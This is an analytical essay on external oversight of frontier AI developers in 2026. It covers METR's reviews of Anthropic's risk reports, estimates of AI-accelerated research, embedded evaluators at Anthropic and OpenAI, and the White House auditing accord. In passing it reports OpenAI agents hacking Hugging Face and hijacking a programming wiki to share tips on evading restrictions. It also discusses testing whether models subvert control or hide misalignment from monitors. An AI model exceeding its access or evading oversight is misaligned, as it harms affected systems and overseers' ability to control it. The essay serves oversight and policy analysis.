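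The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR was open about the other terms. Until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could withdraw without outsiders knowing. It could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR pointed out a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

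Under these terms, the report put little competitive pressure on the companies. Readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left when it disliked the findings. A finding about all four companies together gives customers no reason to choose one over another, so none of the four could expect to gain much by being the most careful.

Stricter terms might have produced no report, since no company was obliged to participate and METR had no established process to offer. The pilot showed that four competitors would let the same outsider examine their unreleased models, on a schedule that did not depend on a product launch. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If it does, removing the option to withdraw silently would be an easy way to make participation more meaningful.

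### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The company based its case on eight claims. The first was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Later claims were that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if such misalignment existed.

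In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

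METR seems to have relied mostly on the first of Anthropic's eight claims, which will weaken as AI progresses. If a model's limitations would remain reassuring for two more years at the old pace of progress, doubling the pace would cut that to one year. METR has not estimated how much more progress it would take before the limitations stopped being reassuring, but two weeks later it published evidence that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled.

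Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made Jurkovic and colleagues think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Earlier in the year, METR and other outsiders had found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, some of which the company fixed.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing the company's comments, but changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's restraint counts in its favour, though the review probably did the company little damage. A customer who checked only whether METR agreed that the risk was low would have found that it did in October 2025 and in March, May, October and November 2026, however weak METR thought the supporting argument was.

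### How much faster Anthropic's research had become

METR's next project examined Anthropic's research itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October to find out how quickly its models were improving and how much of the improvement came from AI doing the research.

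They measured progress mainly with an internal Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends a good deal on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for alternative analyses, and 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other developers. METR estimated about 2 for well-specified tasks, and said that neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it. Messier work, where answers are hard to check, may not have sped up as much.

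METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably contributed more in late 2025.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not part of the project, estimates how much research labour must have increased if the pace of AI progress has doubled. Cotra reasons that models improve partly through more training compute and partly through better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, it must have grown by the square of that speedup, or four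 to nine times. Researchers need still more labour to keep up the same pace as they use up the easier ideas, so Cotra puts today's figure at perhaps ten times.

Cotra calls this result very uncertain, but it roughly matches informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimate the effect on their own work at about twelve times. Outsiders could do the calculation because METR was free to publish the headline estimate, but they could not check why METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration because Anthropic redacted those reasons.

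### The August report and the declared threshold

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

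In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

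In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold at the time.

Anthropic's public sentence fairly stated its central estimate but was misleading because it omitted how close the estimate was to the threshold. The evidence is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and that difference matters under the company's own framework.

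Even with METR's later figures, people can reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.7. A strict reader of the framework might say that this falls short of 2. Cotra, reading the same framework and assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The word "expects" supports Cotra's reading, because a company at 1.7 and accelerating can expect to reach 2 soon.

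Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires, and it amended the document twice in the following weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic publishes its risk report, with "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 12 August | METR staff start work inside Anthropic |
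| 26 October | Anthropic files its prospectus |
| 29 October | METR staff finish |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its criticism of the August report |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic declares the threshold met |

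Anthropic said that it based its decision, which came five days after METR's review, on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes this explanation from the second amendment. The decision therefore does not concede that the July models had crossed the line, or show that Anthropic was correcting an understatement METR had exposed. It is also consistent with the judgement about Mythos 5.2 a day earlier because, as Zinner points out, that judgement concerns a single model, while the decision concerns the direction of the company's research.

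Anthropic's first warning came three days before METR published, which also doesn't fit the simple explanation. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, attributes that warning to Anthropic's internal estimates and its expectations of future models. Amodei had also written publicly in September about AI speeding up its own development. A company selling shares has a legal reason to be frank about such developments, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

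None of this rules out METR's influence. Its staff had discussed this question with Anthropic's researchers for eleven weeks, finishing four days before 2 November. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, so it presumably saw a draft before publication. The prospect of publication may have affected the wording of the first amendment. METR and Anthropic may also have reached similar conclusions from the same data. Dated drafts of the filings, and a record of what the decision-makers had read, might show whether METR influenced the decision.

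The May review may have had an earlier effect. In it, METR told Anthropic to consider research acceleration short of full automation and to report indicators that would give earlier warning. By August, Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research and was giving METR a private report with such indicators. The timing is consistent with METR's influence, but Anthropic had good reasons of its own to track how fast its research was speeding up.

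Declaring the threshold met also cost Anthropic less than it might once have, because the company had weakened its pause pledge in February.

### Redaction and reputation

A bad review can hurt a developer only if people outside the company learn of it and believe it, and redaction interferes with both. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its planned redactions, and METR judged them small and reasonable. But METR said that one redacted detail, how far Opus 4's training had been scaled up, mattered to its conclusions. Anthropic then described in the public version what it had withheld. A year later Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

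The company may not have become more secretive in principle. Details of how quickly and by what methods a developer is improving its models are worth more to a competitor than most evidence about sabotage. But the same details show how close the developer is to a dangerous threshold. Redaction will therefore tend to be heaviest where outsiders most need the evidence, even if the developer acts in good faith.

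METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly where, but they can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from it. METR itself wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

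Anthropic could have redacted the passages from the private report showing that its public report had understated the acceleration, but it let METR publish them. The understatement was the most embarrassing finding, though it was harder to notice than the speed-up itself. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story from the day METR published, has a headline and summary about how fast Anthropic is moving, which could sound like good news to an investor.

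In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and would have liked fewer redactions, but accepted them if the alternative was no report. Mowshowitz also supported a proposal that Congress subpoena the company and read the full version. Legislators could then examine the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors, if they kept it confidential, but customers and investors would still have to rely on METR's assessment.

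## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR had been working inside Anthropic for a month when Dario Amodei promised, on 12 September 2026, to make such access permanent. In his essay on pacing, he asked every frontier developer to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, meaning outside organizations whose staff work inside the company. He said Anthropic would do so whether or not its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching promise the same day, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

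The promises test the race argument, because this kind of openness can put a developer at a disadvantage. Evaluators take up employees' time, could carry secrets to a competitor, and may publish something embarrassing. OpenAI matched the first promise within a day. If the developers had cared only about staying ahead, neither would have gone first, and a rival would have left the one that did to accept those disadvantages alone.

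One company quickly matched the other's promise, but the agreements that followed differed substantially. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees access. OpenAI announced pilot projects with four organisations on 16 November, on narrower terms than Anthropic's.

Anthropic also gave up less by going first than the dates suggest, since METR's staff were already inside the company. Both companies were responding to the same pressure, and might have made similar promises even if neither had been watching the other. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic researcher had resigned days before Amodei's essay, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. Later in September, both companies signed the White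 House accord, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

### Why access before release matters

Customers can reward or punish a developer only for what they can see, which is mostly how its released products behave. Until recently, outside evaluators saw little more, and often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a model's final version can miss a rogue deployment or sabotage of a successor's training, since either could happen while only the company's own staff are using the model. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging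 Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development.

An earlier incident shows how little customers may know. According to Nolan, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to share tips on evading restrictions. OpenAI did not disclose the incident until outside researchers found out, so customers could not have taken it into account before then.

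In the two-firm game, the less likely a company is to be caught, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. If outsiders learn of one internal incident in twenty, an evaluator who could read the incident records might raise that to one in two, which would cut the necessary penalty by 90%. The evaluator would strengthen the incentive without a new law or greater concern about safety among customers.

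Early access also affects when evaluators can report a problem. METR's March review of Claude Opus 4.6 came after the model's release. An evaluator who watches the training can raise a problem while the developer can still change the training or postpone the launch. But a finding at that stage can also cost the developer more in delayed sales, giving it a stronger motive to dispute the finding or block its publication.

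### What the agreements allow

METR's team at Anthropic can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors, according to a report for a Japanese news site (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). This is close to the equal access that Amodei had promised.

OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the analysis of what happens inside a model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for all four. Apollo Research published some of its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published some of its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

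| | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and duration | Six people, with permanent access promised | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
| Questions | Safety practices, incidents, and the alignment of models during and after training | Apollo: four agreed claims. METR: its own priorities within one training run. Transluce: how good OpenAI's alignment tests are |
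| Models and records | Nearly the same as for Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, some unreleased, with training, testing or monitoring records that depend on the project |
| Staff and messages | Employee-like access | Apollo: free discussion only with pre-approved employees. Nobody: internal Slack messages |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
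| Payment | METR takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic and not depend on it | Disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff |
| Publishing refusals | METR could disclose redactions in its November assessment and say whether its findings depended on them | Apollo can explain redactions and refused confirmations. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined |

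Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting control, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether their written reasoning would reveal such attempts. OpenAI could fail on these specific points, which makes examining them more useful than an open-ended review. But the results would not cover serious weaknesses elsewhere, such as poor protection of model weights.

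METR has a narrower scope but more freedom within it. Its first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and METR decides what to search for in that run and which experiments to try. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. The rule has some merit, because a researcher may be wrong about another team's project, and a company has more to lose from a false formal statement than from a careless remark. But the rule also gives OpenAI some control over the information that is hardest to find in documents. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

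Outside evaluators were brought in so that people other than a company's existing overseers could also judge its models, and Transluce's terms conflict most directly with that purpose. Its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish their results on it. If that model turned out to be deceptive, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full report, while customers, insurers and rival developers would learn nothing from it. The committee may well act on such a finding, but it was already responsible for overseeing OpenAI.

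Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements, although it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire turned down. Goodfire's help may make OpenAI's models safer, but a report written mainly for a developer puts little outside pressure on that developer.

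### What a published refusal tells readers

An evaluator's right to report a refusal can change what a developer decides to show. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a developer has a serious hidden problem. A developer with such a problem refuses a particular request 60% of the time, and one without it refuses 10% of the time. If the evaluator publishes a refusal, readers should raise their estimate from 20% to 60%. A developer with nothing to hide would therefore usually do better to agree to the request.

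The effect mostly disappears if honest developers also refuse often. If they refused half of such requests to protect trade secrets, the same refusal would raise the estimate only to 23%. Anthropic's redactions in November look more like this case, because it would have worried about helping competitors whether or not the evidence was alarming. METR also found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

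Anthropic and OpenAI had both pressed for control over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said the companies worried that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. One said the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time. A month earlier, Amodei had promised publication "without editorial control" and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence".

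Contrary to the simple race argument, Anthropic and OpenAI both admitted outside evaluators despite competition, but competition gave them a reason to limit what the evaluators could tell others.

### SecureBio and Accenture

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

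Anthropic announced its first evaluator since the pledge, Accenture, six days later. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to look for ways to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

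That is a lot of money for this field. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even the deepest audits would cost several million dollars a year. Anthropic's share alone would pay for 40 such audits a year at $5 million each. Money may therefore be less scarce than qualified people whom outsiders would trust.

There are reasons to doubt Accenture's independence. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation. In October, Anthropic said that evaluators should not depend on the developer financially or operationally. Accenture, whose programmers use Claude Code every day, does not obviously meet that standard. Its experience of how businesses use AI could still help it find practical failures that a nonprofit would miss.

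### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman had promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Transluce says in its announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz concludes that the programme as a whole falls short of the promise, but he praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them.

Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) focus on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

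Von Arx argued that employees tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. Internal messages are useful for a similar reason. A policy may require a training run to stop after a warning, while messages show a manager asking someone to restart it quickly. Staff who expect outsiders to read their messages may move awkward discussions elsewhere, but an organisation would struggle to check whether practice matches policy without reading the messages.

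OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads frontier assurance at OpenAI, said the assessors have deep access to the tools and models most important for judging specific safety claims.

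Some of this is fair. A new arrangement with an outside team will probably start small, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the six-week pilot with broader access in early 2027. The lack of a standard is a weaker excuse, because Anthropic had none either, and Altman didn't need one to know whether outsiders could read the same messages as an employee. If the 2027 terms are close to Anthropic's, the November agreements will look like a cautious beginning. Otherwise, it will be fair to say that OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise without accepting comparable terms.

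### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers while developers were negotiating with evaluators. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who denied in an open letter on 8 October that they had mishandled sensitive information.

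The letter also warned that OpenAI's descriptions of the firings, inside and outside the company, had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI said the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. That involvement makes both the information they held and their dismissal more sensitive.

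The two accounts disagree about facts that only OpenAI's records could settle. If the researchers did breach confidentiality, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act. A company that cannot stop its staff from passing on secrets will also be slower to embed outside evaluators, who could do the same.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder. An employee who sees a problem must guess whether telling an outsider will count as cooperation or as a leak, and the penalty for guessing wrong now looks severe. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by stating in writing what staff may tell each evaluator without asking first. The list of pre-approved employees does this for the people on it, but others may prefer to say nothing, especially if OpenAI would find out that they had spoken to Apollo.

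If Apollo reported how many employees approached it and how many conversations OpenAI approved, readers could see whether people were talking. A very low number would be hard to interpret on its own, but a sharp fall would be worrying.

### Whether METR can check Anthropic

The harshest criticism of Amodei's plan came four days after the pledge, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check, for reasons that would apply to most small evaluators.

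The most serious objection is that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules would disqualify an auditor with comparable ties. METR also accepts free use of developers' models, which would otherwise be expensive. Gyges traces some of METR's funding to donors who have invested in Anthropic.

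METR is also small. It has told journalists that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people at one developer are more than a sixth of METR's staff, and sending teams of that size to four developers would take 24 people, or about two-thirds. A rule against working at two developers at once would prevent METR from sharing a team between them.

Finally, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR's staff know this, so they have a reason not to be too troublesome. Gyges thinks Anthropic should at least have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable oversight powers, beyond the right to publish.

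Gyges fears that others will attribute more authority to METR than it has ever claimed. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. That answers the charge that METR presents itself as a regulator, but a company might still benefit if the public thought METR was one.

METR's conduct since then is better evidence of its independence. A captive evaluator would probably have softened both its November assessment and its criticism of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic allowed both to be published and has not withdrawn METR's access. However, it had recently promised that access in public and was preparing to sell shares, so a quarrel with METR would have been unusually damaging.

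The episode counts against Gyges's claim that METR cannot be a meaningful check. It does not show what would happen in the harder case, where METR said that a particular Anthropic model was too dangerous to release. Both findings concerned the pace of research and the quality of a report, and METR still agreed that the current risk was low.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Training may simply have taught models to do well on the available tests. An accountant who disagrees with a company can appeal to shared rules, but an embedded evaluator often has only expert judgement. When the evidence stays secret, other experts cannot correct that judgement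 or build standards from it.

*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Without an agreed test, six people with excellent access may learn a great deal but still be unable to convince skeptics.

### The comparison with bank examiners

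Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The Federal Reserve and other US regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks year-round. Economists have studied whether this supervision changes what banks do.

Examiners spend more time on banks that worry them, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser avoided this problem in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020) by comparing banks of similar size in different Federal Reserve districts. The largest banks in each district receive extra attention from supervisors, even when banks of the same size elsewhere do not. The study found that banks with more attention made less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less.

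This suggests that close scrutiny need not weaken a company's competitive position. In the two-firm game, it would mean that being careful reduced profit by less than firms supposed. But the largest banks, which have resident examiners and most resemble a frontier developer, have no close match in other districts, so the result is weaker evidence about them.

Bank regulators also have powers that METR lacks. They can order a bank to change its practices, fine it and remove its managers, and their confidential ratings affect what it pays for deposit insurance. METR can publish its findings, which a bank examiner generally may not do, but it cannot make Anthropic do anything. The banks in the study may have been careful because of what regulators could order, so the study doesn't show whether examiners with no such powers but a right to publish would have had the same effect.

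Even examiners with legal powers can be lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compared federal and state supervisors who take turns examining the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. It found that federal supervisors lowered the banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and that states with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures.

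"Inconsistent Regulators: Evidence from Banking" found no support for the idea that state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Concern for the local economy explained more of the difference. If AI evaluators behave similarly, cutting their personal ties to developers may not be enough to prevent leniency. Evaluators could go easy on a developer because they believe it is the most responsible of the competitors and don't want to damage it. That belief might be common among people who choose to work on AI safety, and disclosure forms would not reveal it.

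A 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by David Beim, a finance professor, found that examiners relied on banks' cooperation to get information, and that some thought they would learn more by avoiding confrontation. A similar pressure leads METR to leave out some unflattering claims. Unlike METR, bank examiners could demand documents if a bank didn't cooperate.

Some remedies from banking would transfer easily. US law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving their post before they can work for a bank they examined, and regulators move examiners between banks so that they do not grow too attached to one. OpenAI's agreements already include cooling-off periods. Rotation would be harder, because there are few qualified evaluators and each needs time to understand a developer's systems.

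### Inspections in the nuclear industry

American nuclear plants offer a closer parallel, because the companies set up the inspections themselves. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within a year of the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors, some on loan from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and rate it from 1, the best, to 5. The ratings are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection costs the company money.

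This penalty does not depend on customers, and none of the arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI includes anything like it. If an insurer or lender acted on an embedded evaluator's full report, redaction would matter less, because the insurer or lender could see the evidence that the company kept from its rivals.

The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why the companies accepted such close inspection. Another serious accident at any plant could have shut down the whole industry, so each company had a direct interest in the others' safety. AI developers share some of this interest, since a disaster at one could bring severe restrictions on all.

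The nuclear companies in INPO mostly had regional monopolies, so they did not compete for customers. An engineer from one company could inspect another's reactor and take home a better procedure without harming either company. Anthropic and OpenAI would not accept inspectors on loan from each other, so they have to use independent organisations. A ban on working at both companies at once would protect trade secrets, but it would make it harder for those organisations to carry good practices from one company to the other, which is one of INPO's main benefits.

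INPO also struggled when a company ignored it. Rees recounts how it warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing report to the company's board, and the company's top executives left soon afterwards. INPO's criticism carried far more weight after the regulator had shut the plant.

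## The White House accord and legal duties to be audited

Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators access voluntarily, and either could later decide that the access is too burdensome and end it. A rule that binds every competitor removes one reason to end it, because no firm falls behind its rivals by complying.

Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before its only rival finishes an equally good one, and that either model would speed up its owner's research. If only the first developer must wait 75 days before using its model for research, the rival gets a 45-day head start. If both must wait, the first developer starts on day 75 and the rival on day 105, so each is delayed by 75 days but the first developer keeps its 30-day lead.

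This works only if the rule covers the competitors that matter and breaking it leaves a company worse off than following it. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 partly meets the first condition and barely meets the second.

### Six signatories and four commitments

Trump and the six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four commitments:

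1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this, receives reports from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

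Banks have long organised their risk controls in similar layers. The fourth commitment could be more useful than it looks, because a board that hears only from managers may learn about a problem late. An auditor who reports to the board gives it a second source of information.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies understood they had to police themselves (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The task force that oversees it, the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

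The accord's formal penalty, *F* in the two-firm game, is zero. A president can hurt a company in other ways, since the government buys a lot of technology, but a company couldn't easily predict whether a bad audit would lead a president to do so. On the day of the signing, Trump also promised never to stifle the technology's growth.

The accord could still help if developers are in a stag hunt, because a joint public promise gives each company some reason to expect its rivals to be careful. But that expectation will fade unless companies can see whether their rivals have kept the promise, and under the accord, auditors report to each company's own board.

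All six companies except xAI had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, but those came with no monitoring. The new accord is better in this respect, at least on paper, because an outsider is supposed to check each company's controls. It also leaves room to turn the commitments into law later.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

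| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

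The last item is an intention. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by then.

The deadlines are in an awkward order, because each company can hire its auditor a month before it has to have any standards for the auditor to apply. If the board committee meets on the last permitted day, it may be reviewing compliance with standards that the company finished the same day, so the first meetings will probably be about plans.

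A harder problem is that each company writes its own standards. Demanding standards are harder to meet, so an auditor who checked only whether each company met its own would reward companies for writing weak ones. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which would help if those were strict, but the December timetable has no date for that work.

The companies also did not agree on when an audit must end or whether anyone outside the company would see the result. A developer could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and asking for a report in 2028. It could truthfully announce that it had hired an external auditor, as could a developer that commissioned three weeks of testing at the lowest assurance level or one that gave its auditor a year and full access to its training records.

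It is also unclear who counts as an auditor. Avani Desai, whose company sells AI assurance, asks who audits the auditors in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a technology auditor argues that a credible market would protect auditors who work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Both may be right about the gap, but they have a commercial interest in rules that would exclude cheaper competitors.

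A body run by the industry could fill this gap. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory organisation for stockbrokers. The Authority can fine brokers and bar them from the business because the law requires nearly all of them to belong to it. Without such a law, an AI body could expel a developer but couldn't stop it from releasing models.

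### Companies outside the accord

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both train their own large models and made the 2023 commitments. This may have more to do with who came to the White House that day than with any objection to audits. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not sign either.

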